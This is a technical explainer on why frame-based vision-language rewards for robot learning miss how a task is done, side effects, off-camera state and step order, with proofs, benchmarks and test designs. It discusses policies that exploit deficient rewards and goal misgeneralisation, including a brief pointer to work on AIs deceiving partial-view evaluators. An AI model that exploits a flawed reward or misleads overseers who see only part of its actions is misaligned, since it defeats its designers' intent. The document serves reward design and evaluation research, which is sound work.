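# What frame-based vision-language rewards miss: how a task is done, side effects and what the camera does not show

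## What a vision-language reward scores

A vision-language reward is a number that a pretrained model computes from camera images and a written instruction. A learning algorithm uses it to train a robot or a simulated agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, and a reward function returns the reward for that step. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy. An execution is one complete attempt at a task, from first action to last. Training adjusts the policy so that its executions collect more reward on average. The algorithm maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

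The designer therefore uses the reward to specify what the robot should do. Engineers used to write it by hand. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, gives the example of a robot that must put a bowl on a plate. The hand-written reward measures the distance to the target and adds a success condition, such as the bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open. Code like this needs the bowl's position, which is easy to get in a simulator and hard to get in a kitchen, and somebody has to write it again for the next task. Learning the reward from human judgements avoids the code but requires a lot of labelling. Using a vision-language model (VLM), which has learned from images or video together with text, takes less work. It can already estimate how well a picture fits a sentence, so the designer can describe the task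 in a sentence and have the model score the robot's camera images against it.

Such a score is used mainly for training. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, also describe systems that leave the policy unchanged, sample several candidate actions from it and carry out the one with the highest predicted reward. An error in the reward limits both uses.

### One image, one sentence, one number

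The simplest version dates from October 2023. Earlier attempts to get rewards out of VLMs had mostly needed extra training on robot data or elaborate procedures for extracting a score. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an untouched model could do the job. They used CLIP, which consists of two encoders: one turns an image into a vector, the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. CLIP's training on pairs of images and captions pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

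$$R(s)=\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Here $s$ is the state of the simulated world, $\mathbf{u}$ is the text encoder's vector for the instruction, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the image encoder's vector for the camera's picture of $s$. A cosine near 1 means a close match. The system encodes the instruction once, before the agent acts, and stores the images as the agent acts. It then encodes the images in batches, computes a cosine for every step, and passes the results to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

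There is an optional refinement. The designer supplies a second, neutral sentence, such as "a humanoid robot", beside the goal sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling". Call the normalised vectors of the two sentences $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, the normalised vector of the image $\mathbf{s}$, and the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ $L$. The refined reward is

$$R(s)=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\rVert^2$$

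With $\alpha=0$ the reward is the plain cosine again, since $\lVert\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\rVert^2=2-2\,\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ for vectors of length one. With $\alpha=1$ it ignores everything in the image vector that does not lie along the line from "robot" to "robot kneeling". This is meant to remove irrelevant detail, but Rocamonde and colleagues concede that they cannot be sure the line captures everything relevant. That uncertainty matters more in a furnished room than in an empty simulator, because a detail such as a broken vase has little to do with the direction from one sentence to the other.

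They tried eight tasks on a simulated humanoid, with the plain cosine and the first prompt they wrote for each. A human rater, one of the paper's authors, watched 100 executions per task and counted an execution as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of its 100 steps. Five tasks scored 100%: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, standing with both arms raised, and doing the side splits. Hands on hips reached 64%. Arms crossed and standing on one leg scored 0%. CLIP probably could not tell crossed arms from ordinary standing, and standing on one leg may have failed because the simulated feet are round. Kneeling worked only with the largest CLIP model then public, and the three smaller ones they tried all scored 0%.

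Each of the eight instructions names a pose, such as kneeling or doing the splits, that a person could recognize from a single photograph without knowing what happened before it. Rocamonde and colleagues deliberately restricted themselves to goal-based tasks, whose true reward is 1 in a goal state and 0 elsewhere, because these are the easiest to specify for a model that matches images with text. They named video encoders as the way to go beyond such tasks. Even so, their criterion for kneeling requires that the robot not be losing its balance, which is hard to judge from one still image.

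The group also fixed the camera in place, angled slightly downward, because in the standard version of the simulator it moves with the humanoid, which made some of the tasks impossible to judge. On the kneeling task, the success rate was 36% with the original set-up, 91% with more realistic colours and textures, and 100% once the camera was fixed as well. Most of the gain came from the colours and textures, but somebody still had to notice that the view was wrong and correct it by hand, since nothing in the formula would have revealed the problem.

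This is the simplest case of a frame-based reward, meaning one that scores a single image at a time or combines such scores without regard to order. Averaging the cosine over an execution still gives a frame-based reward, because the same frames played backwards have the same average. Discounting gives earlier frames more weight than later ones, but each frame's score still depends on that frame alone.

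### What current models read and return

Few recent systems are this simple. Tian and colleagues define a reward model for robots as a map from a sequence of observations and an instruction to a sequence of scores. Much of the variation between systems is in what the observations contain. A reward model's evidence is everything it receives about an execution.

A single frame is still a common input. It is fast, and the robot can use the score while it works. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that states which look alike can mean different things depending on what came before. A half-open drawer, for example, may be opening or closing. Other models take a pair of frames, usually from before and after an action, and judge the change between them. This suits local feedback, but errors accumulate when many small judgements are added together.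 A video reward reads several frames in order, covering either the execution so far or the whole execution once it is over. The whole execution gives the most information, but the score comes too late to guide the robot during the task. Some models accept synchronised images from several cameras, and a few also take the robot's joint readings or chosen actions.

Outputs differ as much as inputs, and the common name "reward" hides it. Liang and colleagues sort the 114 methods by the question that the output answers:

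| Family | Question the output answers | Methods | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | 12 | RoboReward grades a finished execution from 1 to 5 |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | 29 | GVL estimates a percentage of completion for each frame |
| Relative | Which is better? | 23 | Robo-Dopamine rates the change between two states from −1 to 1 |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it in, and how much time or future reward is left? | 26 | RynnValue estimates the seconds to completion |
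| Hybrid | Several of these at once | 24 | Robometer returns progress, success and a preference between two executions |

The 2023 CLIP reward is in the absolute-progress row, although it only measures how well an image matches a sentence. A true progress score estimates how much of the task is complete at each moment, usually as a number from 0 to 1. A preference ranks one execution above another without placing either on such a scale, so both may be bad.

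A reward model's output determines how the reward can be used. A ranking is enough to pick the best of ten recorded executions, whereas a policy in training responds to every rise and fall of the score. The evidence the model sees limits what the reward can reflect, whatever form the output takes. A model that sees only the last frame may return a grade, a percentage or a probability, but none of them can depend on what happened in the middle. Longer input does not guarantee that the model uses it, however, and the reward models in the two kitchen examples below were given video of the mishap.

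### Four gaps

A requirement can go missing from a frame-based reward in four ways. They overlap, but they call for different evidence.

Process is how a task is carried out, as opposed to the state it ends in. Tian and colleagues recorded a robot told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models they tried still gave high scores. If the bowl only rocks and settles back in place, the final frame looks the same as after a careful lift, and only the frames between the first and last show the collision.

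A side effect is a change to the surroundings that the task did not call for. In another of their examples, a robot has to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate, and some of the nuts land outside the plate. The spill stays in view after the pouring ends, so a single late frame can show it. It is uncertain whether the spill lowers the score, because the instruction mentions a cup, a plate and nuts but not the table.

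Off-camera state is any fact about the scene that the reward's cameras do not show, because it is out of frame, hidden behind something or not visible at all. Suppose a robot puts a carton of milk in the fridge, and the open door blocks the camera's view of the shelf. The camera does not show whether the carton is upright or on its side and leaking. The heat of a hob ring that is no longer glowing is also off-camera state, even when the camera points straight at the ring.

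The fourth gap concerns temporally extended intent, where an instruction requires steps to happen in a certain order, a condition to last, or something never to happen. For example, "Wash the lettuce before you chop it" specifies an order, but a bowl of wet, chopped lettuce looks the same whichever step came first. Similarly, a pan that has simmered under its lid for ten minutes looks the same as one whose lid went on just before the picture.

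One event can fall under more than one heading. If the bowl had tipped over and stayed there, the collision would have been a fault of process that also left a side effect. Many reward errors fall under none of the four headings. Liang and colleagues test cases that include motion without its intended effect, such as a rag that sweeps the table but leaves the stain, and objects delivered to the wrong place. A well-placed camera shows the stain and the misplaced object in the last frame. If the score is high anyway, the model has misread the images it was given, and a better model might score the same images correctly.

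A vision-language reward can miss a requirement in three ways. The instruction may leave it out. Zhang and colleagues observe that language tends to leave the physical details of a task open, especially in longer tasks, and few people who ask for nuts on a plate add that the table should stay clean. The instruction may include the requirement but the images may not show it, as with the milk behind the fridge door. Or both may contain it and the model may give it no weight, as with the lid, where the instruction explicitly ruled out the collision. Rewriting the instruction is a sensible first step when it left something out, but doesn't help when the images lack the information. Rocamonde and colleagues expected better models to reduce misreading, but they also expected the danger of an incomplete specification to grow with tasks that are hard to put into a single prompt, and they advised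 independent monitoring of any agent trained this way.

### A deficient reward and a wrongly learned goal

All of these are faults in the reward. A robot can also go wrong under a correct reward, and that problem needs a different fix.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "goal misspecification" for cases where developers give a system a goal that imperfectly represents the one they intend, and "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. The standard example of misgeneralisation is a video-game agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for collecting the coin.

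In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use a mouse in a maze to explain how this happens. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" mostly lead to the same behaviour. Training never finds the perfect policy, only one within some margin of it. The group proved that if the share of training mazes where the two goals require different behaviour is no larger than that margin, a policy that heads for the corner can still fall within it. To address this, they change the training mazes, using an adversary to find layouts where the policy falls short of the best achievable performance. They state that this method assumes the reward reliably favours the true goal in those unusual mazes. A vision-language reward with one of the four gaps breaks that assumption, because it can give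 full reward to the behaviour that the unusual cases should expose.

Checking how the reward scores a failed execution separates the two problems. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the expert was replaced with one that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it, even as it collected negative reward. The reward was correct, but the policy had learned the wrong goal. In the lid and bowl examples, the bad execution scores high. More varied training scenes would not help in those cases, because the policy is already doing what the reward favours.

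The check also settles an ambiguous case. Suppose no training scene had a bowl within reach of the lid, so the policy never met a collision. If the reward would have scored a collision as highly as a clean lift, it was deficient all along, even though the policy's clumsiness around bowls could look like a failure to generalise. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* notes that both problems can occur together, because developers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalise badly from it. From here on, the subject is the deficient reward, where the model, on the evidence it receives, scores an execution as a success that the designer would reject.

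## Sorting requirements by the evidence they need

A designer can look for these gaps before training. They first list everything the robot should and should not do, including requirements the instruction doesn't state. For each item, the designer asks whether the reward's input contains enough information to show if the robot met the requirement, setting aside for now how good the model is.

Listing a task's requirements takes some care. When Liang and colleagues annotated 1,117 videos of real robots, they broke each instruction into units, such as the right object, the right destination and any step that has to come first, and gave each unit a rule for keeping its credit. A placement that must last loses its credit if the robot undoes it, but a required action keeps its credit after the robot moves on. For comparison, they also kept a second set of labels that added up completed actions,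 and the final scores from the two sets differed in over a third of the executions.

Take a robot with the instruction "Take the sponge out of the sink, then put the mug in." The designer probably wants five things:

- The mug ends up in the sink and the sponge on the counter.
- The sponge comes out before the mug goes in.
- The robot lifts the mug and does not drag it.
- Everything else in the kitchen stays where it was.
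- The mug stays in one piece.

The instruction covers only the end state and the order.

### Same evidence, same score

A reward model computes its score from the instruction and the evidence. If two executions of the same instruction produce the same evidence, they get the same score, whatever else is different about them. (A model that samples its answers may return two different numbers, but the odds of each number are the same.) Write $E(\tau)$ for the evidence from an execution $\tau$, and let $c(\tau)$ be 1 if the execution meets a requirement and 0 if it does not. The reward can judge the requirement only if, for every pair of executions,

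$$E(\tau_1)=E(\tau_2)\;\Rightarrow\;c(\tau_1)=c(\tau_2)$$

If this holds for every pair, some rule maps the evidence to the right answer, although a particular model may not have learned it. If it fails for even one pair, no such rule exists.

The evidence thus sorts all possible executions into groups, and executions that give the reward model the same input belong to the same group. More frames or another camera can split a group but never merge two, provided the model still receives the old input. A gap closes only when no group contains both compliant and non-compliant executions. Until then, extra evidence narrows the gap if it leaves fewer non-compliant executions in a group with a compliant one.

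Engineers who monitor machinery for faults use the same test. *Distributed Analysis for Diagnosability in Concurrent Systems* (2015) defines a fault as not diagnosable if two infinite runs give the same observations and only one contains the fault. The definition also requires detection within a finite delay. Delay matters for a robot too, because a requirement that can be checked only from the complete recording gives no guidance during the task. For systems with a finite model, *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) describes a "twin plant" that tracks every pair of runs with matching observations. Its size grows only with the square of the system's, so a computer can search it efficiently. There is no finite model of a kitchen, so the designer has to think of the pairs. Finding two runs that look the same when only one meets the requirement proves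 that a gap exists, but failing to think of such a pair is weak evidence that there is no gap.

In its strict form, the condition almost never fails, because no two recordings match pixel for pixel, even when they differ only in flicker and sensor noise, which don't show whether the robot dragged the mug. A practical test uses probabilities instead. Suppose that among executions ending in a certain kind of frame, a share $p$ met the requirement. The best possible guess from that frame is wrong in a share $\min(p,1-p)$ of cases. If the robot in the recordings lifted the mug nine times out of ten, a reward that always counts the mug as lifted is right 90% of the time. That figure depends on how the recorded robot behaved, so it falls if a new policy drags the mug more often.

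### Five ways to put a mug in the sink

Suppose one camera stands on the counter and points at the sink. A glass stands behind the camera, out of its view. A second camera across the room covers the sink and the end of the counter with the glass, and the robot has a force sensor in its wrist. In all five executions, the mug ends up in the sink and the sponge on the counter. The table shows whether each kind of evidence can distinguish the one clean execution from each of the other four, assuming that dragging leaves no mark and that hitting the glass does not visibly jolt the arm.

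| What went wrong | Final frame, first camera | Full video, first camera | Full video, both cameras | Force sensor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot dragged the mug across the counter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It knocked the glass off behind the first camera | No | No | Yes | Only if the hand or the mug hit the glass |
| It put the mug in before taking the sponge out | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the order of the weights it lifted |
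| It cracked the underside of the mug | No | No | No | Shows a hard landing, but not the crack |

A reward that receives only the final frame must give all five cases the same score. Video from the same camera distinguishes the dragged mug and the wrong order from the rest, but not the clean execution, the broken glass and the cracked mug from one another. The second camera distinguishes the broken glass from the other two. A combination of sources can distinguish any two cases that at least one of the sources can, so adding the force sensor to the two cameras also distinguishes this cracked mug from the clean execution.

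Knowing that the mug landed hard still does not settle whether it is damaged, because a sturdier mug can survive an equally hard landing. The designer should therefore treat each "yes" with some suspicion and look for a new execution that would produce the same evidence but differ on the requirement. For example, the second camera shows the glass but not a spoon that falls behind the fridge, and the requirement "everything else stays where it was" covers both. Sometimes it is easier to change the requirement. A force sensor can settle "no hard landings", which the designer may accept as a substitute for "no cracks".

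Liang and colleagues made a similar judgement for each camera view in their benchmark. They recorded whether a condition held and, separately, whether the view showed it, and they rated the view as sufficient, partial or insufficient for judging the task. On a research platform with up to three cameras per robot, over a third of the single views were partial or insufficient. They left an effect unresolved when no view could establish it.

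### Missing or unused

A "yes" in the table means only that the evidence differs. If a reward model receives the full video and still gives the dragged mug a top score, it failed to use information that was in the video, and a better model might use it. If it gives the cracked mug a top score, no model could have done better with those images. A designer who confuses these two failures may replace the model when the robot needs a sensor, or add a sensor when it needs a better model.

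Two recent studies suggest that VLMs leave much of the visual information they receive unused. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in which the model failed to encode the necessary visual evidence from errors in which it encoded the evidence but failed to use it. The study looks for this evidence with probes, small tools that try to read facts such as an object's colour, material or shape from the model's internal layers. It estimates that unused evidence accounts for 84.4% of errors in LLaVA and 70.0% in Qwen, two open VLMs, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% that allow for imperfect probes. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) also found unused visual information on all four tasks it examined. On recognising art styles, performance would have risen by 33.3% if the model had used this information in its answer.

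Recognising colour and art style is very different from detecting a robot's collision, so the percentages may not carry over to rewards. In both studies, though, the images contained the answer, so better models can reduce these errors. A better model still could not detect the crack under the mug from images that do not show it.

An easy way to tell the two apart is to show people exactly what the reward model received and ask them whether the robot met the requirement. If they can reliably tell, the input contains the necessary information. Otherwise the information is probably missing, although a model may pick up a detail that people overlook. A designer who was in the room and heard the glass break is a poor judge, because they know more than the input shows. People who see only part of a scene face the same limit as the reward, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) develops the theory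 of this limit for human evaluators.

### What adding up frame scores throws away

Some systems receive the information and then discard it by design. Suppose the instruction is "Salt the pan, then pepper it". The robot puts each shaker back after use, and the grains are too small for the camera. Either order then produces the same frames in a different sequence. If the reward scores each frame $o_t$ separately and training adds up the scores without a discount, then for any reordering $\sigma$ of the $T$ frames

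$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(o_t)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(o_{\sigma(t)})$$

because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The same goes for a system that turns each frame into a vector $\mathbf{v}_t$ and compares the average, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbf{v}_t$, with the instruction. Such a system may take in a whole video and yet have no way of telling which shaker came first. A better image encoder would not help, since the averaging removes the order afterwards. The frames have to go into a model that processes them as a sequence, and even then only measurement can show how much the order affects the score.

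Discounting makes the total depend on order, but it favors the order that puts the higher-scoring frame first, which may not be the order in the instruction. For example, if the salting frame scores 0.6, the peppering frame scores 0.2, and $\gamma=0.9$, then salting first gives $0.6+0.9\times0.2=0.78$ and peppering first gives $0.2+0.9\times0.6=0.74$.

Frame-based rewards can still be useful for some tasks with an order. If the robot puts the mug in the sink before it takes the sponge out, both are briefly in the sink together, which never happens in the right order. A frame-based reward could penalize that moment. The designer should therefore check whether the wrong order passes through a visible state that the right order avoids, which is not the case with the salt and pepper.

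### Tasks that no reward on the current state can express

Some tasks can't be judged from the present alone, even if everything in it is visible. A Markov reward depends on the current state, and possibly on the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study which tasks such a reward can express. They consider tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each definition, they prove that no Markov reward works for some tasks in some environments. In one example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions is acceptable. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward can rank those four policies above all the others, because whether a step to the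 left is correct depends on the steps before it.

A kitchen version of another of their examples shows why. A robot wipes a chopping board and then a table. It has a blue cloth and a green one, and it must not use the same cloth twice. The state at the table does not record which cloth it used on the board. Let $f$ be the reward for a choice of cloth at the board and $g$ the reward for a choice at the table. Blue then green has to beat blue then blue, and green then blue has to beat green then green:

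$$f(\text{blue})+\gamma g(\text{green})>f(\text{blue})+\gamma g(\text{blue})$$

$$f(\text{green})+\gamma g(\text{blue})>f(\text{green})+\gamma g(\text{green})$$

The first line requires $g(\text{green})>g(\text{blue})$ and the second requires the opposite, so no choice of numbers works. Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states, and in nearly every setting a Markov reward could not express some of the sets. The share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

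The theorem is narrower than it may sound. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that when a task is just one fixed policy with one action per state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. For example, a designer could reward blue on the board and green on the table. But Skalse and Abate consider this standard too weak. In complex environments, training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

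The contradiction disappears if the state at the table records which cloth the robot used on the board, because the reward for green can then be high after blue and low after green. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) extends this to any preference over histories that satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice. Such a preference has a utility function $u$, so the reward for a new step $x$ after a history $h$ can be $u(h\cdot x)-u(h)$, where $h\cdot x$ is the history with $x$ added. Over a whole execution, these differences add up to the utility of the complete history, apart from a constant. In general, computing them requires a memory of everything that happened, but much less memory is often enough. Bowling and colleagues report that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves counterexamples like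 the two-cloth one with a simple procedure for constructing the state.

A reward machine is a compact form of such memory. It has a finite set of states, here "nothing wiped", "blue used", "green used", "done" and "failed", and rules for moving between them and assigning reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as holding enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again.

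*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) tests this with camera images. A language model translates the instruction into a reward machine, a VLM labels which conditions hold in each image, and the machine keeps track of what has happened. In one grid task, the agent had to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order. Policies trained this way always succeeded, compared with 31% for policies trained with a VLM that estimated progress on the whole instruction and 14% for those trained with a VLM that judged success directly. The policies in both comparisons had their own memory, so a lack of memory does not explain the difference. Experts wrote the reward machines used in training, but the language model produced an equivalent machine in 114 of 120 runs.

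They also measured the effect of memory on its own, using 200 ideal executions of "reach a triangle, then reach a circle". The VLM received the frames in random order and estimated progress for each. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.541 with the frames' true order, where 1 is perfect. When the environment coloured visited objects yellow, so that each image showed which objects had already been reached, the correlation rose to 0.878. When the system instead split the execution at the triangle and scored the two parts separately, the correlation reached 0.986.

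However, a reward machine can only keep track of what the VLM labels. In a simulated task of closing and locking a drawer and a window, policies succeeded 53% of the time with the VLM's labels and 97% with correct ones. The gap arose because the VLM did not reliably recognise a closed drawer or window. Parac and colleagues add that these machines cannot express properties such as counting.

Some requirements depend on what the agent could do, whether or not it ever tries. Skalse and Abate discuss one such instruction, "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", and prove that Markov rewards typically cannot express tasks of this kind. A camera-based reward has a further problem, because the cameras may record the same movements whether or not the door behind the robot has locked.

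### An image is not the state

Abel's theorem assumes that the reward function receives the true state, but a camera provides less information. A vision-language reward may therefore need memory for two reasons, which *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) distinguishes. The system observes only part of the world, and the structure of the task, which a reward machine represents, may itself require memory.

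Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained a model to score a pair of camera images against a sentence. They used 24 simulated manipulation tasks and trained the model to rank states as the simulator's own reward does. The model uses two views so that an important object is less likely to be hidden, but the researchers acknowledge that the reward is still not a function of the true state. Two states that produce identical images get the same score, even if they differ in something relevant that the cameras do not show.

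Krack and colleagues train their policies with a success signal from the simulator plus a bonus $\gamma\phi(s')-\phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\phi$ is the image score. A bonus of this form provably leaves the best policy unchanged if $\phi$ is a function of the state. They say this guarantee does not apply to their model, although the two cameras in their simulator usually show the whole scene.

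Their wording needs a small correction, because with a fixed, noise-free camera every state has exactly one image, as Rocamonde and colleagues assume. The score is then still a function of the state, and the guarantee holds. It can fail when the camera moves or noise changes the picture. Several states can also share one image, so the reward the designer wants is not a function of the image. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the success signal to which the bonus is added, and that signal is available in a simulator but not in a kitchen.

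Krack and colleagues suggest giving the reward model a memory unit or letting it observe the whole trajectory. The reward then depends on a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible true states given everything observed so far, and they note that the guarantee can be recovered in this form. This works well for a carton of milk that tips over just before the fridge door blocks the view, since the earlier frames make it likely that the carton is now on its side. It doesn't help detect the crack under the mug if the landing looked normal, because two executions with the same images throughout lead to the same belief, so the whole mug and the cracked one still get the same reward.

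## Testing whether the reward notices how the task was done

A robot has to put a ceramic bowl in a storage box. In one execution it lowers the bowl into place. In another it lets go too early, and the bowl lands on its side, bounces and comes to rest upright. Both executions end with the bowl upright in the box, so only a reward that uses the earlier frames can score them differently.

The dropped bowl example comes from *Task Success is not Enough* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an early study of executions that reach the goal in an undesirable way. A designer can build a test from similar pairs.

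### The same-end-state test

Both executions in a pair follow the same instruction and reach the same end state, but one is acceptable and the other is rough, unsafe or careless. The reward model scores each of them, and the designer counts how often the acceptable one scores higher. For $N$ pairs, with $\tau_i^{+}$ the acceptable execution and $\tau_i^{-}$ the careless one, the result is

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[R(\tau_i^{+})>R(\tau_i^{-})]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[R(\tau_i^{+})=R(\tau_i^{-})]\Big)$$

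where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A reward that guesses scores about 0.5, and so does one that gives both executions the same score. With 100 pairs, guessing lands between 0.4 and 0.6 about 95% of the time, so a result of 0.58 means little.

The end states have to match in everything the camera shows. If the careless robot leaves juice on the table, the juice is visible in the last frame, and a reward can pass the test without using the rest of the video. Running the test on the last frames alone checks for this problem, because the result should be close to 0.5 if the end states match.

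Some models compare two executions side by side instead of scoring each one, and testing them requires two more controls. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, a 2026 study of whether VLMs can detect unsafe moments, uses both in its pairwise test. Half of its 500 image pairs contain one failure and one safe moment. The other half contain two failures or two safe moments, to catch a model that always picks one image over the other. The study also randomises the image order in case the model favours a position.

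A high result still doesn't show that training will favour the careful execution, because the test doesn't measure how much the rewards differ. Suppose the reward comes only at the end, with $\gamma=0.99$. A careful execution scores 1.0 after 100 steps and a rough one scores 0.95 after 50. The careful execution correctly gets the higher score, but its discounted value is only $0.99^{100}\times1.0\approx0.37$, compared with $0.99^{50}\times0.95\approx0.57$ for the rough one, so training favours the rough one. The designer should therefore compare the totals that the learning algorithm will maximise.

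### GPT-4V as a critic

For a study published in February 2024, Guan and colleagues filmed 175 videos of 51 household tasks and arranged them into 114 test cases. Most of the videos show a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot's gripper. Each case has one acceptable video, two videos with the same fault and a list of what went wrong. The faulty executions all do what the instruction asks. In one, a robot hands a person a pair of scissors points first.

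The group gave GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, up to 30 frames from a video in their original order and asked it to list any undesirable behaviour. It caught 69% of the annotated faults, and 62% of its criticisms were valid. Most of its errors were descriptions of things that were not in the video. The researchers counted 116 of these among 262 criticisms. GPT-4V also passed only 6% of the acceptable videos, so a reward that deducted a point for each criticism would have penalised careful executions along with careless ones. Gemini 1.0 Pro, which could take only 16 images, passed 72% of the acceptable videos but caught only 18% of the faults.

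People then checked whether each event GPT-4V criticised had occurred, standing in for a perfect detector. GPT-4V received a list of the events that had not occurred and could revise its answer. The share of its criticisms that were valid rose from 62% to 98%, and it now passed 98% of the acceptable videos. But a real system would need separate tools to confirm each collision or spill, and their mistakes would carry over into the result. The check also can't reveal a fault that GPT-4V never mentioned. The share of faults GPT-4V caught fell from 69% to 63%, because it tended to delete a partly wrong criticism instead of correcting it.

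Guan and colleagues also ran a version of the paired test. When GPT-4V was given an acceptable and a faulty video together, it chose the acceptable one 96% of the time. It did much worse on pairs of equal quality. It rated only 4% of the equally good pairs as equal, although the second video was a mirror image of the first, and it rated none of the equally faulty pairs as equal. In each case it reported a nonexistent flaw in one video and called the other perfect. A policy in training often produces executions of similar quality, and such a judge would add noise to their ranking. Some of the faults in the unequal pairs, such as spilled juice, stay in view until the end, so GPT-4V may have made some of its correct choices from the last frames.

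The main obstacle seems to have been perception. When the group replaced each faulty video with a written account of what happened, the text model GPT-4 found the fault in 110 of 114 cases. They caution that whoever writes the account has already picked out the important events, such as when a bowl "lands on its side, bounces," which is much of what the critic has to do when it is given a video.

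### Scores that rise through a collision

Tian and colleagues used recordings of real robots to test models built specifically to produce rewards. The recordings come from RoboArena, where people at several sites run policies on robots and score each execution from 0 to 100. They used 723 tasks with two to six executions each. For every pair of executions of the same task with different human scores, they checked whether the reward model ranked the two in the same order as the human scores.

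The test compared three models: GVL, ReWiND and Robo-Dopamine. GVL gets its progress estimates from a general VLM, in this case GPT-5. ReWiND is trained on successful demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them. Robo-Dopamine is a VLM with further training on progress labels. On the 427 pick-and-place tasks, the models' rankings matched the human order in 72% to 77% of pairs. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position. On the 47 tool-use tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard, it was between 52% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

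These figures do not measure only how the task was done, because the end states also differ. One robot may have finished the task while the other dropped the object, and a model can rank that pair correctly without noticing how either robot moved. A low figure for tool use may mean that the model could not tell whether the whiteboard was clean. Tian and colleagues also summed the scores of all frames, and since progress scores are not negative, a longer execution can get a higher total just because it has more frames.

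The group's recordings of the lid and the nuts give more direct evidence about whether the reward depends on how the task was done. All three models' scores kept rising while the lid struck the bowl, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND rose from frame to frame as nuts fell outside the plate.

ReWiND's training objective suggests why this happens. For a demonstration of $T$ frames, training minimises

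$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t-\frac{t}{T}\right)^2+\left(r_t^{-}\right)^2$$

where $r_t$ is the model's score for the demonstration at frame $t$ and $r_t^{-}$ is its score for the altered copy. The target for a demonstration is simply the share of its length that has passed. Halfway through, the target is 0.5, whether or not the arm has just hit something. If a demonstration includes a collision and still succeeds, the model learns to raise its score through the collision. The altered copies have a target of zero, but they come from shuffling or otherwise changing successful demonstrations, so they rarely show what a real accident looks like.

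GVL's prompt presents the frames in random order, with an instruction to judge each one independently, so GVL is a frame-based reward in this experiment. Even if GPT-5 recognised the collision, it could lower the scores of only the frames that show it.

### Whether a shortage of failures is to blame

Tian and colleagues blame the training data. Researchers record robots mostly to teach them by imitation, so they keep the expert demonstrations and discard the failures. Reward models trained on these demonstrations learn what progress looks like, but the data contains few examples of behavior people would reject.

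To test this, the group put examples of failure into GVL's prompt and measured its accuracy again. They tried three levels of detail:

- **Text:** a short summary of common failures on the task, which a language model compiled from the RoboArena evaluators' comments. This made little difference.
- **Text and video:** the same summary with frames from real failures. Accuracy rose by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing, where the faults are obvious, such as grabbing the wrong object. It did not help with the hardest tasks.
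- **Text, video and scores:** the same material with a score for every frame of the failure. Accuracy rose by about 10% even on tool use and pouring.

Nobody had scored the failures frame by frame, so the group had GVL score each pair of executions ten times. They kept a set of scores that ranked the two executions in the same order as the human evaluator had, and used the scores for the worse execution as the example.

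GVL scored the same executions before and after, so the improvement shows that it had not been using all the information in the images. That counts against the objection that reward models fail only because they lack touch, sound and force. Tian and colleagues add that people judge these executions accurately without force readings. This is a reasonable reply, although an evaluator who runs the robot may see or hear things that its cameras miss.

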